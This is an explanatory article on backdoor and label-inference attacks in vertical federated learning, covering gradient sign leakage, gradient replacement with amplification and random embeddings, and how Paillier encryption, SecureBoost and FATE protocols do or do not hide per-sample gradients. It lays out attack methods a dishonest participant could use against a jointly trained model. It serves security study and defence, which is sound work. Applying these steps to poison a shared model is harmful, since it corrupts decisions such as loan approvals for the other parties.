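# Backdoor attacks on vertical federated learning and whether encrypting messages prevents them

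## What is vertical federated learning, and what is a backdoor in it?

Vertical federated learning lets organisations that hold different data about the same people train one machine-learning model together without sharing their records. Usually only one of them knows the outcomes the model must predict. In a backdoor attack, a dishonest participant plants hidden behaviour in the joint model, so that inputs it chooses get the prediction it wants while other predictions stay normal. Many systems encrypt the messages participants exchange, and researchers have asked whether encryption that keeps the data private also stops a dishonest participant from doing harm.

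According to *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022), Google proposed federated learning in 2016 for millions of phones, whose data would stay on the device while a central server coordinated the training. If all the data were in one table, with a row for each person and a column for each kind of fact, each phone would hold a few complete rows. Researchers call this the horizontal case. In the vertical case, each participant holds a few columns for everybody.

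*Vertical Federated Learning* (Li, Thapa and colleagues, 2023) uses the standard example of a bank and a retailer with the same customers. The bank knows which borrowers repaid their loans and which defaulted. The retailer knows what those people buy, which may help to predict default, but privacy law and its own commercial interest keep it from sharing the purchase records. The facts that go into the model are its features, and the outcomes it learns to predict are its labels. The bank, which holds the labels and starts the training, is the active party. The retailer, which has only features, is a passive party. *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues) notes that the label holder keeps the finished model and that the other parties usually want to be paid for their features.

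The Chinese online bank WeBank has used vertical federated learning with an invoice agency to build risk models for business customers. Liu, Kang and colleagues reported fast growth in commercial projects of this kind in 2022, but Wu, Qin and colleagues still judged real-world deployment limited in *Vertical Federated Learning in Practice* (2025).

### One training step

Before training, the parties must match their rows by customer ID. They use private set intersection, a cryptographic procedure that finds the IDs they have in common without revealing the others. Training then repeats a short cycle many times.

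The active party draws a small random batch of shared customers, and every party looks up its own features for them. Each party then runs its features through its bottom model, the part of the joint model that it keeps on its own machines. The notation here comes from Liu, Yi and Chen (2020), in *Backdoor attacks and defenses in feature-partitioned collaborative learning*. For customer $i$, party $k$ holds the features $x_i^k$, and its bottom model $G_k$ has adjustable parameters $\theta_k$. The output is a vector, the embedding:

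$$H_i^k = G_k(\theta_k, x_i^k)$$

Each passive party sends its embeddings to the active party. The bank normally has features too, such as account histories, and so runs a bottom model of its own. A top model on the active party's side combines the embeddings into a prediction. The simplest one adds them up,

$$H_i = \sum_k H_i^k$$

and applies softmax, a function that turns a vector of scores into probabilities: class $j$ receives $S_j = e^{h_j} / \sum_v e^{h_v}$, where $h_j$ is the $j$-th entry of $H_i$. The active party compares these probabilities with the true label $y_i$ and computes a loss $\ell$, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse.

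Now the information flows back. The active party works out the per-sample gradient $\partial \ell / \partial H_i$, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each entry of the sum changes. Since $H_i$ is a plain sum, a small change in anyone's embedding changes $H_i$ by the same amount, so one gradient serves all parties. The active party sends it out, and each party applies the chain rule of calculus to get the gradient for its own parameters:

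$$\nabla_k \ell = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H_i}\,\frac{\partial H_i^k}{\partial \theta_k}$$

The active party sends the first factor. The second depends only on the receiving party's own model and features, so that party can compute it locally. The product of the two factors, averaged over the batch, is the party's local gradient. The party moves $\theta_k$ a small step in the opposite direction to reduce the loss.

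As an example with invented numbers, let the two classes be "repaid" and "defaulted", in that order. For one customer who defaulted, the bank's bottom model outputs (1.0, 0.2) and the retailer's outputs (0.5, −0.7). The sum is (1.5, −0.5), which softmax turns into probabilities of about 88% and 12%. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the per-sample gradient is the vector of probabilities with 1 subtracted at the true class, here (0.88, −0.88). Suppose the retailer's model consists of two weights, each multiplied by a single shopping feature whose value is 2. By the chain rule, the gradient of those weights is (1.76, −1.76). With a step size of 0.1, the retailer lowers the first weight by 0.176 and raises the second by the same amount, so its next embedding for this customer is roughly (0.15, −0.35). Even if the bank changes nothing, the joint model now puts the chance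 of default at 21%, up from 12%. The retailer made this improvement without being sent the label.

### Fixed and trainable top models

A sum followed by softmax has no parameters to learn, so it is a fixed top model. Liu, Kang and colleagues call this design aggVFL in their survey. In the other common design, splitVFL, the active party trains its own top model, typically a small neural network that takes the concatenated embeddings as input. The training cycle is the same, except that the active party also updates its top model at each step and returns a separate gradient $\partial \ell / \partial H_i^k$ to each party, because the embeddings no longer all affect the prediction in the same way.

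Accuracy is some reason to prefer the trainable version. When Liu, Yi and Chen gave the active party one extra layer of 32 units, accuracy rose from 95.7% to 97.1% on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but only from 88.5% to 88.7% on NUS-WIDE, a set of images with accompanying text.

The choice also changes how much a passive party can work out about the rest of the system. Under a fixed sum, its embedding has one entry per class, each in effect a vote for that class, and anyone who knows the protocol knows how the votes are used. A trainable top model can accept embeddings of any length, and their entries can take on whatever meaning improves its predictions. The passive party receives gradients from this model but cannot inspect it, and the model changes at each training step. Fu and colleagues therefore consider labels safer with a trainable top model, although their attacks still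 recover many of them.

### Why every party is needed for a prediction

After training, no one holds the whole model. The retailer has its bottom model and its purchase records, and the bank has the rest. To score a new loan applicant, the bank has to send the applicant's ID to the retailer, get an embedding back, and feed it to the top model along with the bank's own embedding. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *VILLAIN* that the retailer may never learn the prediction.

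In horizontal federated learning, by contrast, each client ends up with a copy of the complete model and runs it alone on its own data. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (2026), a survey of collaborative learning, describes a separate line of work that trains on vertically split data but also lets each participant predict by itself. The attacks discussed here are on vertical methods in which the participants predict together.

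Joint prediction helps an attacker considerably, because a malicious retailer still supplies part of the top model's input directly on the day the bank decides on a loan. In the horizontal setting, a malicious client can influence the shared model only during training, and its trigger must then somehow reach the copies that other people run. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (Liu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case, in which the attacker follows the protocol throughout training and only later swaps its honest embeddings for ones typical of the class it wants. Removing a suspect is also difficult. *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) observes that the other parties cannot simply carry on without one party's embeddings and typically have to rebuild the system from scratch.

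### Backdoors and how to measure them

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that gives an attacker-chosen prediction on chosen inputs and leaves other predictions normal. The pattern that activates it is the trigger, and the prediction that the attacker wants is the target class. A corrupt retailer might choose "will repay" as the target class and some odd combination of cheap purchases as the trigger. Anyone who knew the combination could then get a loan. (Some authors also count untargeted attacks, which aim for any wrong answer, but most of the work on vertical learning concerns a specific target.)

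Triggers come in several forms. In their digit experiment, Liu, Yi and Chen gave the attacker the lower half of each image, and the trigger was four pixels there set to full brightness. The attacker added it to 600 of the 60,000 training images and 100 of the 10,000 test images. For NUS-WIDE, the trigger was a feature that some samples already had, a value of 1 in the last of the 1,000 text features, so the attacker didn't need to alter any input. The attacker wanted the model to label all such samples "buildings". Of the 152 in the training set, 125 were labelled "animal" and only three "buildings". An attacker can also add its pattern directly to the embedding it sends, instead of to the raw features.

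Liu, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Batch Label Inference and Replacement Attacks in Black-Boxed Vertical Federated Learning*, write the attacker's two aims as a single loss. With $o_i$ for the joint model's output and $\tau$ for the target class, it is

$$\mathcal{L}^b = \frac{1}{N_{cln}} \sum_{i \in D_{cln}} \ell(o_i, y_i) \;+\; \frac{1}{N_{poi}} \sum_{i \in D_{poi}} \ell(o_i, \tau)$$

The first term covers the $N_{cln}$ clean samples and is small when the model predicts their true labels. The second covers the $N_{poi}$ poisoned samples, which carry the trigger, and is small when the model assigns them to the target class whatever their true label. Each term is an average over its own set, so the poisoned samples together count as much as all the clean ones together. With 600 marked digits out of 60,000, one poisoned image counts about a hundred times as much as one clean image. The formula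 describes the attacker's goal, but a passive party cannot minimise it directly because it has neither the labels $y_i$ nor the outputs $o_i$. It has to steer the training through the messages it sends and the updates it makes to its own model.

A backdoor attack is measured by its attack success rate, which is the share of attacked samples that the model assigns to the target class, and by main task accuracy, which is the share of ordinary samples that the model classifies correctly. An attack needs both to be high, because a model that predicted "will repay" for every sample would have a perfect attack success rate, but the bank would soon notice the losses. A well-made backdoor is much harder to detect by ordinary testing. If 1% of the test samples carry the trigger and the model misclassifies all of them, overall accuracy falls by at most one percentage point.

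Researchers compute these measures differently, which matters when comparing figures across papers. Zhao and colleagues worry that a large class can dominate both, so they replace accuracy with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms within each class and then weights all classes equally. They also compute the attack success rate for each class and average the results. That average includes samples whose true class is already the target, so even a perfect model with no backdoor scores 50% with two classes and 10% with ten. A success rate of 50% on a two-class loan model may therefore mean that the attack did nothing.

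### The attacker's position

The attacker is normally a passive party. An active party could easily plant a backdoor, since it holds the labels and can change those of the poisoned samples before computing the gradients. Liu, Yi and Chen set that case aside as easier, and they expect attacks by passive parties to be more likely in practice.

An attacker that is a passive party has full control of its own side. It can alter its features, train its bottom model however it likes, send any embeddings, and rescale, replace or otherwise change the gradients it receives before the update. In the usual protocol, it knows which customer each row refers to and can choose which rows and training rounds to tamper with, but it cannot change the order in which the active party draws batches. Most studies assume a single attacker. *BadVFL* (Naseri, Han and De Cristofaro, 2023) also considers several colluding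 participants that each insert a piece of the same trigger.

The attacker in vertical federated learning cannot see the labels or the loss, and has no access to a trainable top model or to the other parties' features and bottom models. A malicious client in horizontal learning has complete feature sets, its own labels and a copy of the entire model, so it can attach the target label to a triggered sample and train on the pair. But the server averages the client's update with those of many honest clients, which dilutes the backdoor. In the vertical setting, as Liu, Yi and Chen stress, there is no such averaging, and the attacker contributes to the prediction for every sample in every batch.

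In most published attacks, the attacker makes up for the missing labels with a little outside knowledge. VILLAIN, for instance, starts from one sample that the attacker knows belongs to the target class. Bai and colleagues consider this a modest requirement, but Zhao and colleagues doubt that a passive party would even know what the classes are.

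## How can a party without labels plant a backdoor?

A passive party cannot plant a backdoor in the ordinary way, by relabelling samples that carry the trigger, because it has no labels. Liu, Yi and Chen showed in 2020 that it can get much the same effect by changing the gradients it receives, because under the usual loss a sample's gradient depends on its label in a very simple way. The attack is easiest to follow when the parties exchange their messages unencrypted. (Liu, Lou and colleagues credit VILLAIN, from 2023, with the first study of backdoors in vertical learning, but the 2020 paper is three years older.)

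### Reading a label from a gradient

Take one sample under a fixed top model, and let $h_j$ be the entries of the summed embedding, $S_j$ the softmax probabilities and $y$ the true class. Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class:

$$\ell = -\log S_y = -h_y + \log \sum_v e^{h_v}$$

Now differentiate with respect to one entry $h_j$. The logarithm of the sum contributes $e^{h_j} / \sum_v e^{h_v}$, which is just $S_j$, for every class. The term $-h_y$ contributes −1, but only when $j$ is the true class. So

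$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_j} = \begin{cases} S_j - 1 & \text{if } j = y \\ S_j & \text{if } j \neq y \end{cases}$$

Every probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the entry for the true class is always negative and the others are positive. Anyone who receives the vector can therefore read off the label by finding the negative entry. In the earlier loan example, the bank returned (0.88, −0.88), where the first entry is for "repaid" and the second is for "defaulted", so the retailer can tell that this customer defaulted.

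Zhao, Mopuri and Bilen (2020) had published the same derivation a few months earlier in *iDLG*, for systems in which participants share the gradients of a whole model. They tested the sign rule on three image datasets, including one of faces with 5,749 people as the classes. It found the correct label in all 1,000 runs on each dataset, using freshly initialised networks. An older method, which searched for data and labels that would reproduce the observed gradients, got 79% of the labels right on the faces. The sign rule works at any stage of training because it follows from the loss function alone. It requires a separate gradient for each sample, which the active party sends in the basic vertical protocol.

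The leak exposes only the labels of training samples. *KDk* (2024), a paper on defences against label inference, points out that no gradients flow at prediction time, although an attacker can use the labels it has already collected to train a model that guesses the rest.

### Moving the minus 1

The attacker can also use the formula to change what its bottom model learns. The label determines only the position of the −1, and the probabilities $S_j$ depend on the embeddings. Suppose the retailer has marked a defaulter's record with its trigger, and the joint model currently gives this customer a 20% chance of repaying. The bank returns (0.2, −0.2). The retailer adds 1 to the negative entry and subtracts 1 from the entry for "repaid", which gives (−0.8, 0.8). The bank would have sent this same vector if its records had shown that the customer repaid.

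Liu, Zou and colleagues write out this swap for a general target class $\tau$, and an attacker can also carry it out on encrypted gradients. The retailer then updates its bottom model as usual, and the gradient pushes the "repaid" entry of this record's embedding up and the other entry down.

One such update would do little, but over many marked records the retailer's bottom model receives conflicting gradients. Unmarked defaulters still produce correct gradients, which train the model to associate their shopping habits with default. Marked defaulters have similar habits, but their gradients push the model toward "repaid". Only the trigger reliably separates the two groups, so the model can fit both by giving a strong "repaid" output whenever the trigger is present. With a fixed sum, a strong enough output from the retailer outweighs the output of the bank's own bottom model.

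The bank's bottom model receives the true gradient for the marked records, so training will adjust it to counteract the backdoor. But the trigger is in the retailer's features, which the bank cannot see. At best, the bank's model can memorise the individual marked customers, which does not help against a new applicant who carries the trigger.

### Gradient replacement

The swap depends on the attacker finding the minus sign, and a trainable top model spoils this. If the top model is a single linear layer, and $W_k$ holds the weights that it applies to party $k$'s embedding, the party receives

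$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H^k} = W_k^{\top} (S - e_y)$$

where $e_y$ is a vector with 1 at the true class and 0 elsewhere. The weights mix the entries together, so a minus sign can turn up anywhere. Gradient replacement, the main attack in the 2020 paper, avoids the problem by never inferring a label at all. It needs at least one sample that the attacker knows to belong to the target class, and it works as follows.

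1. The attacker chooses some of its samples and adds the trigger to them, or picks out samples that have the trigger already.
2. When the known target-class sample $j$ appears in a batch, the attacker records the gradient that the active party returns for it.
3. For each poisoned sample $i$, the attacker throws away the gradient it received and uses the recorded one, multiplied by an amplification factor $\gamma$.
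4. It treats all other samples honestly.

If $g_j$ is the recorded gradient, the contribution of a poisoned sample to the local gradient becomes

$$\gamma \, g_j \, \frac{\partial H_i^k}{\partial \theta_k}$$

The vector $g_j$ comes from the target-class sample and gives the direction in which the embedding should move. The derivative after it belongs to the poisoned sample, so the update changes the response to the trigger. Under a fixed sum, the recorded gradient differs slightly from what the swap would have produced because its probabilities are those of sample $j$, but its one negative entry is still at the target class. With a trainable top model, the attacker only has to copy the recorded vector and doesn't need to understand it.

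Liu, Zou and colleagues refine the attack in their 2021 version. For each poisoned sample, the attacker picks a known target-class sample in the same batch and sends the poisoned embedding in that sample's slot. The gradient that comes back then reflects the poisoned embedding paired with the target label. If the top model is trainable, the active party also trains it on that pair, unknowingly helping to build the backdoor.

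The attacker tampers only with what happens on its own machines and, in some versions of the attack, with the embeddings it sends. The active party computes the loss from the true labels and returns correct gradients, but it never sees what the attacker does with them. In the simplest version, the embeddings are the genuine outputs of the attacker's bottom model, and the attacker manipulates only how that model is trained.

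### The amplification factor

There are two reasons to scale up the recorded gradient. First, poisoned samples are rare, so they would have little influence in a plain batch average. Second, the recorded gradient shrinks as training goes on. Once the model assigns a 95% probability to the known customer having repaid, the gradient for that customer is only (−0.05, 0.05), which has little effect when applied to a marked defaulter whom the model still predicts will default. Scaling by $\gamma = 10$ makes it (−0.5, 0.5).

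The factor $\gamma$ cannot grow without limit, because the same parameters produce the embeddings of clean and poisoned samples. Liu, Zou and colleagues found that when $\gamma$ was too large, the backdoor worked but the main task failed. They settled on 10, at which both worked well. If 1% of the samples are poisoned, a factor of 10 raises their weight in the average from 1% to about 9%. This is far below the 50% they receive in the attacker's formal objective, which would require a factor of about 99.

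### Random embeddings during training

A trainable top model creates another difficulty for the attacker, because each poisoned sample keeps its true label on the active party's side. If the attacker sends the real embedding of a triggered picture labelled "animal", the active party trains its top model to predict "animal" from that embedding. The attacker's updates move triggered embeddings towards the region that the top model assigns to "buildings", while the top model's updates shift the boundary so that those embeddings are classified as "animal" again. The top model can therefore relearn the correct mapping, even though its owner doesn't know there is a trigger.

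To stop this, the attacker sends a vector of random numbers for each poisoned sample during training, which gives the top model nothing consistent to learn from. The gradients returned for these vectors are useless, but the attacker discards them anyway. It computes the real embedding of the triggered input locally and updates its bottom model with the replaced gradient. It sends a real triggered embedding only at prediction time, and by then that embedding resembles those of the target class.

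The trick makes the attack easier to notice because a small share of the embeddings the active party receives during training are now noise. In the simpler version, an honest participant could have sent every message.

### How well it works

Liu, Yi and Chen tested the attack with two parties, using the NUS-WIDE and MNIST triggers described earlier. On NUS-WIDE, the active party held the image features and the attacker held the text features. On MNIST, each party held half of every digit. At most 1% of the training samples in each dataset carried the trigger. The attacker achieved high accuracy on both the main task and the backdoor task without access to the labels.

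The 2021 follow-up encrypted its messages and reused both designs, with ten known target-class samples. It reported attack success rates above 90% at some values of $\gamma$. For these two datasets, its bottom models had a single middle layer of 32 units. The 2020 and 2021 results establish that the mechanism works, but the models were small even for that time, and the tasks were ones where half a digit is often enough to recognise the whole.

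Xuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning*, tried gradient replacement on larger networks, again with two parties and 1% of the training data poisoned. The results varied much more.

| Data | Bottom model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet18 | 81.0% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
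| ImageNet (larger photographs) | VGG16 | 79.6% | 73.0% | 19.2% |
| BHI (breast tissue images) | ResNet18 | 91.9% | 88.5% | 98.9% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | LSTM | 85.6% | 82.0% | 52.0% |

The IMDB task has two classes, positive and negative, so 52% may be no better than having no backdoor. BHI also has two classes, but the attack clearly succeeded there. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, 44% is well above chance but far from reliable control.

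Xuan and colleagues report that the attack's success depended heavily on which target-class sample the attacker knew. This fits the mathematics, since a sample the model classifies very confidently produces almost no gradient for the attacker to copy. They also criticize the method for ignoring the other party's features, which can outweigh the attacker's when each side holds half of a detailed photograph. They attribute the loss of 3 to 7 points in main task accuracy to the random embeddings. That loss seems large for noise in 1% of the samples, and the amplified updates may have contributed. An active party might not notice the drop, because it doesn't know how accurate the model would have been with an honest partner.

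Xuan and colleagues were promoting a rival attack, for which they report success rates above 93% on all four datasets, so they had no particular reason to tune gradient replacement carefully. In *VFLAIR*, a benchmark of attacks and defences that shares an author with the 2020 paper, however, Zou, Gu and colleagues (2024) class gradient replacement among the attacks that pose a great threat. They also find that, across the eleven attacks they tested, systems with a trainable top model are generally less vulnerable than those with a fixed one. Zhao and colleagues did not include gradient replacement among the nine attacks they compared under uniform conditions in 2026, so there is no equally recent figure for it. Liu, Lou and colleagues describe a later attack, TECB, which first optimises its trigger and then uses gradient replacement to make the model respond to it.

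### Where the known sample comes from

Gradient replacement depends entirely on that one known sample. Liu, Lou and colleagues consider it realistic for an attacker to have a few labelled samples, because it can buy them or find them in public data, and because the parties typically share some examples before training starts. In the retailer's case, the sample could be an accomplice who once repaid a loan from the bank. Zhao and colleagues object that the active party does not have to disclose anything about the task, including the number of classes.

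Their objection is strongest for a trainable top model, the design they study. If the top model is a fixed sum, the attacker knows the number of classes from the length of its own embedding. If the gradients are also unencrypted, the attacker can use the sign rule to sort every training sample into its correct class, and lacks only the names of the classes. Zhao and colleagues themselves outline how an attacker could manage without the names, by planting a separate trigger for each group of samples and finding out after deployment which outcome each trigger produces.

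## What does homomorphic encryption hide during training?

The sign rule works only because the retailer can read the gradient for each customer. Ordinary encryption of network traffic would not stop the retailer from reading it. That encryption protects the bank's messages from eavesdroppers in transit, but the retailer's own computer decrypts them on arrival.

Homomorphic encryption hides values from the participants themselves. The retailer can compute with an encrypted gradient but cannot read it, because someone else holds the key. A system may also need separate encryption for the communication between parties. XFL, an open-source platform for federated learning, uses homomorphic encryption to protect each party's data and separate secure protocols to protect the communication.

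The main alternative to homomorphic encryption is secret sharing. To share the number 7, a party might pick a random number, say 5,281, give it to one participant, and give −5,274 to another. Neither share reveals anything by itself, but together they add up to 7. To add two shared numbers, each participant adds its own shares, while multiplication takes an extra exchange of messages. Computing jointly on hidden inputs in this way is a form of secure multi-party computation. *SecretFlow-SPU* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a general framework for using it in machine learning.

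### Paillier encryption

Vertical federated learning usually uses the homomorphic scheme that Pascal Paillier published in 1999. The key holder picks two large random primes, $p$ and $q$, and publishes their product $n$ as the public key, which anyone can use to encrypt. The primes are the private key.

A message $m$ is a whole number from 0 to $n-1$. To encrypt it, the sender draws a random number $r$ that shares no factor with $n$ and computes

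$$\mathrm{Enc}(m) = (1+n)^m \, r^n \bmod n^2$$

where "mod" means the remainder after division. The random factor is essential. Without it, the retailer could encrypt every plausible gradient with the public key and look for a match with what the bank sent. With it, each number has a vast number of possible ciphertexts.

To decrypt a ciphertext $c$, the key holder uses $\lambda$, the least common multiple of $p-1$ and $q-1$. Raising $c$ to the power $\lambda$ removes the random factor, because $r^{n\lambda}$ always leaves a remainder of 1. The other factor simplifies too. If we expand $(1+n)^m$, every term after the first two is a multiple of $n^2$ and vanishes, which leaves $1+mn$. Therefore

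$$c^\lambda \equiv 1 + m\lambda n \pmod{n^2}$$

The key holder subtracts 1, divides by $n$, and cancels $\lambda$ by multiplying by its inverse modulo $n$.

Multiplying two ciphertexts adds the messages inside them, since the exponents of $1+n$ add up. Raising a ciphertext to a known power $k$ multiplies its message by $k$:

$$\mathrm{Enc}(a)\cdot\mathrm{Enc}(b) = \mathrm{Enc}(a+b), \qquad \mathrm{Enc}(a)^k = \mathrm{Enc}(ka)$$

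With the toy primes 5 and 7, $n$ is 35, $n^2$ is 1,225 and $\lambda$ is 12. Encrypting 3 with $r=2$ gives 683, and encrypting 4 with $r=3$ gives 1,062. A party can multiply these ciphertexts without knowing 3, 4 or their sum, and the product leaves a remainder of 146 when divided by 1,225. To decrypt it, the key holder computes $146^{12} \bmod 1225 = 491$, then $(491-1)/35 = 14$. The inverse of 12 modulo 35 is 3, so the key holder multiplies 14 by 3 to get 42, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 35. This is the sum of 3 and 4.

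Gradients are fractions and often negative, so the parties have to encode them as whole numbers. In fixed-point encoding, they multiply by an agreed scale and round. At a scale of 1,000, 0.88 becomes 880, and −0.88 becomes $n-880$, because the recipient reads anything above $n/2$ as negative. Each multiplication also multiplies the scales, so 0.88 times 2 becomes 880 × 2,000 = 1,760,000, which the recipient divides by a million to get 1.76. After too many multiplications, the number exceeds $n$ and wraps around to a wrong value, which nobody can detect. *Private federated learning on vertically partitioned data via entity resolution* (Hardy, Henecka and colleagues, 2017) reports that a 1,024-bit $n$ allows 19 multiplications at ordinary double precision. The encoding used in the paper left each number's exponent unencrypted, which leaked the number's rough size. Hardy and colleagues considered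 this leak unnecessary and expected fixed-point encoding to work as well.

### The encrypted training step

Liu, Zou and colleagues add a trusted third party to the training cycle. It has no data of its own and only manages the encryption keys. One training step with the bank and the retailer goes as follows.

1. Before training, the third party creates a key pair, gives everyone the public key and keeps the private key.
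2. The retailer computes its embeddings for the batch, encrypts them and sends them to the bank.
3. The bank works out the per-sample gradients in encrypted form and returns them.
4. The retailer applies the chain rule to the ciphertexts and averages over the batch, which gives it an encrypted local gradient.
5. It adds a random mask to this gradient and sends it to the third party.
6. The third party decrypts the masked gradient and returns it. The retailer subtracts the mask and updates its bottom model.

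The bank obtains the gradient for its own bottom model through the third party in the same way. Step 4 is possible because of the form of the chain rule. For a batch $B$, the retailer computes

$$\mathrm{Enc}(\nabla_k \ell) = \mathrm{Enc}\!\left(\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i \in B} \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial H_i}\,\frac{\partial H_i^k}{\partial \theta_k}\right)$$

Only the first factor is encrypted, so the whole calculation consists of scaling ciphertexts by known numbers and adding them up.

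A batch might contain the defaulter from the earlier example, with gradient (0.88, −0.88) and feature value 2, and one other customer, with gradient (−0.30, 0.30) and feature value 1. The retailer holds only ciphertexts of these gradients. It scales them by 2 and 1, adds them and halves the result, which gives an encryption of (0.73, −0.73). If it then adds the mask (412.50, −96.10), the third party decrypts (413.23, −96.83) and learns nothing useful. In a real system, the retailer would draw the mask uniformly from all the numbers below $n$, which hides the gradient completely because the sum wraps around at $n$.

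| Participant | Can read | Holds only in encrypted form |
|---|---|---|
| Passive party (retailer) | Its own features, embeddings and parameters; its batch-averaged local gradient | Per-sample gradients |
| Active party (bank) | The labels; its own features, embeddings and parameters; its batch-averaged local gradient | The retailer's embeddings; per-sample gradients |
| Trusted third party | Masked local gradients | Nothing, since it can decrypt whatever it receives |

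The retailer therefore learns only an average over the batch from the bank in readable form. This blocks the sign rule, although an average can still reveal labels, most obviously in a batch of one. The third party must also be independent. If it cooperated with the bank, or intercepted the traffic between the bank and the retailer, it could decrypt the embeddings and all the gradients. Encryption in transit still matters because it would keep the third party from reading intercepted messages.

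The retailer still knows which customer each encrypted gradient belongs to. It also runs step 4 on its own machines, where nobody checks that it uses each ciphertext as intended.

### Why softmax is a problem

In step 3, the bank must compute encrypted gradients from encrypted embeddings, which the published algorithm gives as a single line. With a fixed top model, the bank can add its own embedding to the retailer's encrypted one. It then needs the softmax of the encrypted sum, which involves exponentials and division by an encrypted number. An additive scheme can't compute this, or even square an encrypted number, because it can produce only weighted sums of encrypted values with known weights.

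One way round this is to replace the loss with a simpler function. Hardy and colleagues do this for logistic regression, a model with two classes and a single weight per feature. Let $x$ be a customer's features, $\theta$ the weights, and $y$ the label, either 1 or −1. Writing $z$ for $y\,\theta^{\top}x$, they replace the logistic loss with the start of its Taylor series around zero:

$$\log(1+e^{-z}) \approx \log 2 - \tfrac{1}{2}z + \tfrac{1}{8}z^2$$

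The gradient for one customer is then approximately $\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\theta^{\top}x - \tfrac{1}{2}y\right)x$. The part in brackets is a weighted sum of the two parties' contributions and the label, so the parties can compute it under encryption.

The approximation is good for uncertain predictions but poor for confident ones. For a customer with label 1 and a score $\theta^{\top}x$ of 0.5, the exact multiplier of $x$ is −0.378 and the approximate one is −0.375. At a score of 3, the exact multiplier is −0.047 but the approximate one is +0.25, so training lowers the score of a correct, confident prediction. This error did little damage in practice. Across nine datasets, Hardy and colleagues found that accuracy and AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, changed by at most 1.8 points. A similar straight-line approximation of softmax would turn the 88% and 12% in the earlier loan example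 into 100% and 0%.

The parties can also compute the function jointly by converting the encrypted values into secret shares and exchanging more messages. The survey by Liu, Kang and colleagues describes one such system, CAESAR, which combines homomorphic encryption with secure multi-party computation and hides everything except the trained models.

The simplest solution is to let the bank read the embeddings. The bank can then compute softmax exactly and encrypt only the gradients it sends back. The retailer gives up some privacy, but it sees the same information during training as in the protocol with the third party. The choice among these methods makes little difference to a backdoor attack by the retailer, as long as the retailer receives an encrypted gradient for each customer.

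### Who holds the private key

The logistic regression system of Hardy and colleagues also gives a third party the private key, but this third party, called the coordinator, runs the training as well. It keeps the weights of the whole model and sends them to both data holders. The bank computes and encrypts its part of the bracketed expression above, then sends it to the retailer, which adds its own part. Each data holder multiplies the encrypted result by its own features, and the coordinator decrypts the gradient and updates the weights. No random mask hides the gradient from the coordinator, and the data holders can work it out by comparing successive versions of the weights.

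Unlike most vertical protocols, the system hides which customers the parties have in common. The coordinator matches the customers and gives both parties an encrypted 1 or 0 for every row that multiplies the row's contribution to the gradient. Unmatched rows therefore contribute nothing, and only the coordinator knows which rows they are. Hardy and colleagues point out that if a batch has only one matching customer, the gradient still reveals that customer's label.

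*SecureBoost* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2019) gives the private key to the active party and needs no third party. The system trains decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. For every customer $i$, the bank computes the first derivative $g_i$ and the second derivative $s_i$ of the loss with respect to the current prediction, encrypts both, and sends them to the retailer.

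The retailer sorts the customers into groups by the value of one of its features, such as monthly spending, and adds up the ciphertexts within each group. The bank decrypts the totals and uses them to score each possible way of splitting the customers into a left group $L$ and a right group $R$:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_{i\in L} g_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i\in L} s_i + a} + \frac{\left(\sum_{i\in R} g_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i\in R} s_i + a}$$

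Here $a$ is a constant that discourages overfitting. The bank tells the retailer which split scored best, and both repeat the process on the smaller groups. The bank does all the nonlinear steps in plaintext, so they need no approximation and the trees are as accurate as ones trained on pooled data.

The retailer never sees a gradient, or even an average of gradients, in plaintext. It learns which customers end up together in a branch, and *Hyperparameter Optimization for SecureBoost via Constrained Multi-Objective Federated Learning* (2024) warns that this grouping may leak private information. Gradient replacement has no direct counterpart here because the retailer has no bottom model to update with the gradients, but the retailer could still report false totals.

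Hardy and colleagues assume that participants are "honest-but-curious", meaning that they follow the protocol and do not collude, but try to learn what they can from the messages they receive. They argue that this assumption is reasonable because both data holders want an accurate model. It fails for a retailer that wants the model to approve bad loans. Liu, Kang and colleagues compare 22 cryptographic schemes for vertical learning and list only one as designed for participants who break the protocol.

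### Cost and current practice

Homomorphic encryption slows training and increases the amount of data sent. Hardy and colleagues estimated that it made their training about a hundred times slower. For a million rows and 100 features, one pass through the data meant sending almost a gigabyte, since each encrypted number took up 256 bytes instead of the usual four or eight. They used a 1,024-bit key, but current standards call for at least 2,048 bits, which doubles the size of every ciphertext and slows the arithmetic further. Later tree systems reduce some of this overhead by packing the two derivatives for a customer into one ciphertext.

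Neural networks are even harder to train under encryption. In the protocol of Liu, Zou and colleagues, the retailer must do at least one encrypted multiplication per weight for every sample. ResNet18, a network they used for photographs, has about 11 million weights, so a batch of 128 samples would need at least 1.4 billion multiplications. Even at an optimistic 10,000 a second on each of 16 processor cores, one training step would take about two and a half hours. Liu, Kang and colleagues found that cryptographic methods for neural networks either use only shallow models or protect only some of the messages.

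Liu, Zou and colleagues describe their setting, in which a passive party sees only batch averages, as in line with FATE, an open-source platform that began at WeBank. However, FATE's older neural-network component does not match that setting. According to FATE's *Heterogeneous Neural Networks*, the passive party decrypts the error for the output of its own bottom model, which is its per-sample gradient. The bottom model can then train at normal speed, but the passive party can read the per-sample gradients that the 2021 protocol was supposed to hide. The component's official documentation nevertheless says it will "reveal no information of each private data provider".

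FATE's *Hetero NN* documentation for version 2.0 describes two protections that users can select. SSHE combines homomorphic encryption with secret sharing in the layer that joins the parties' embeddings. FedPass scales and shifts the values inside the network by amounts that depend on secret random "passports". It uses no homomorphic encryption and runs almost as fast as unprotected training.

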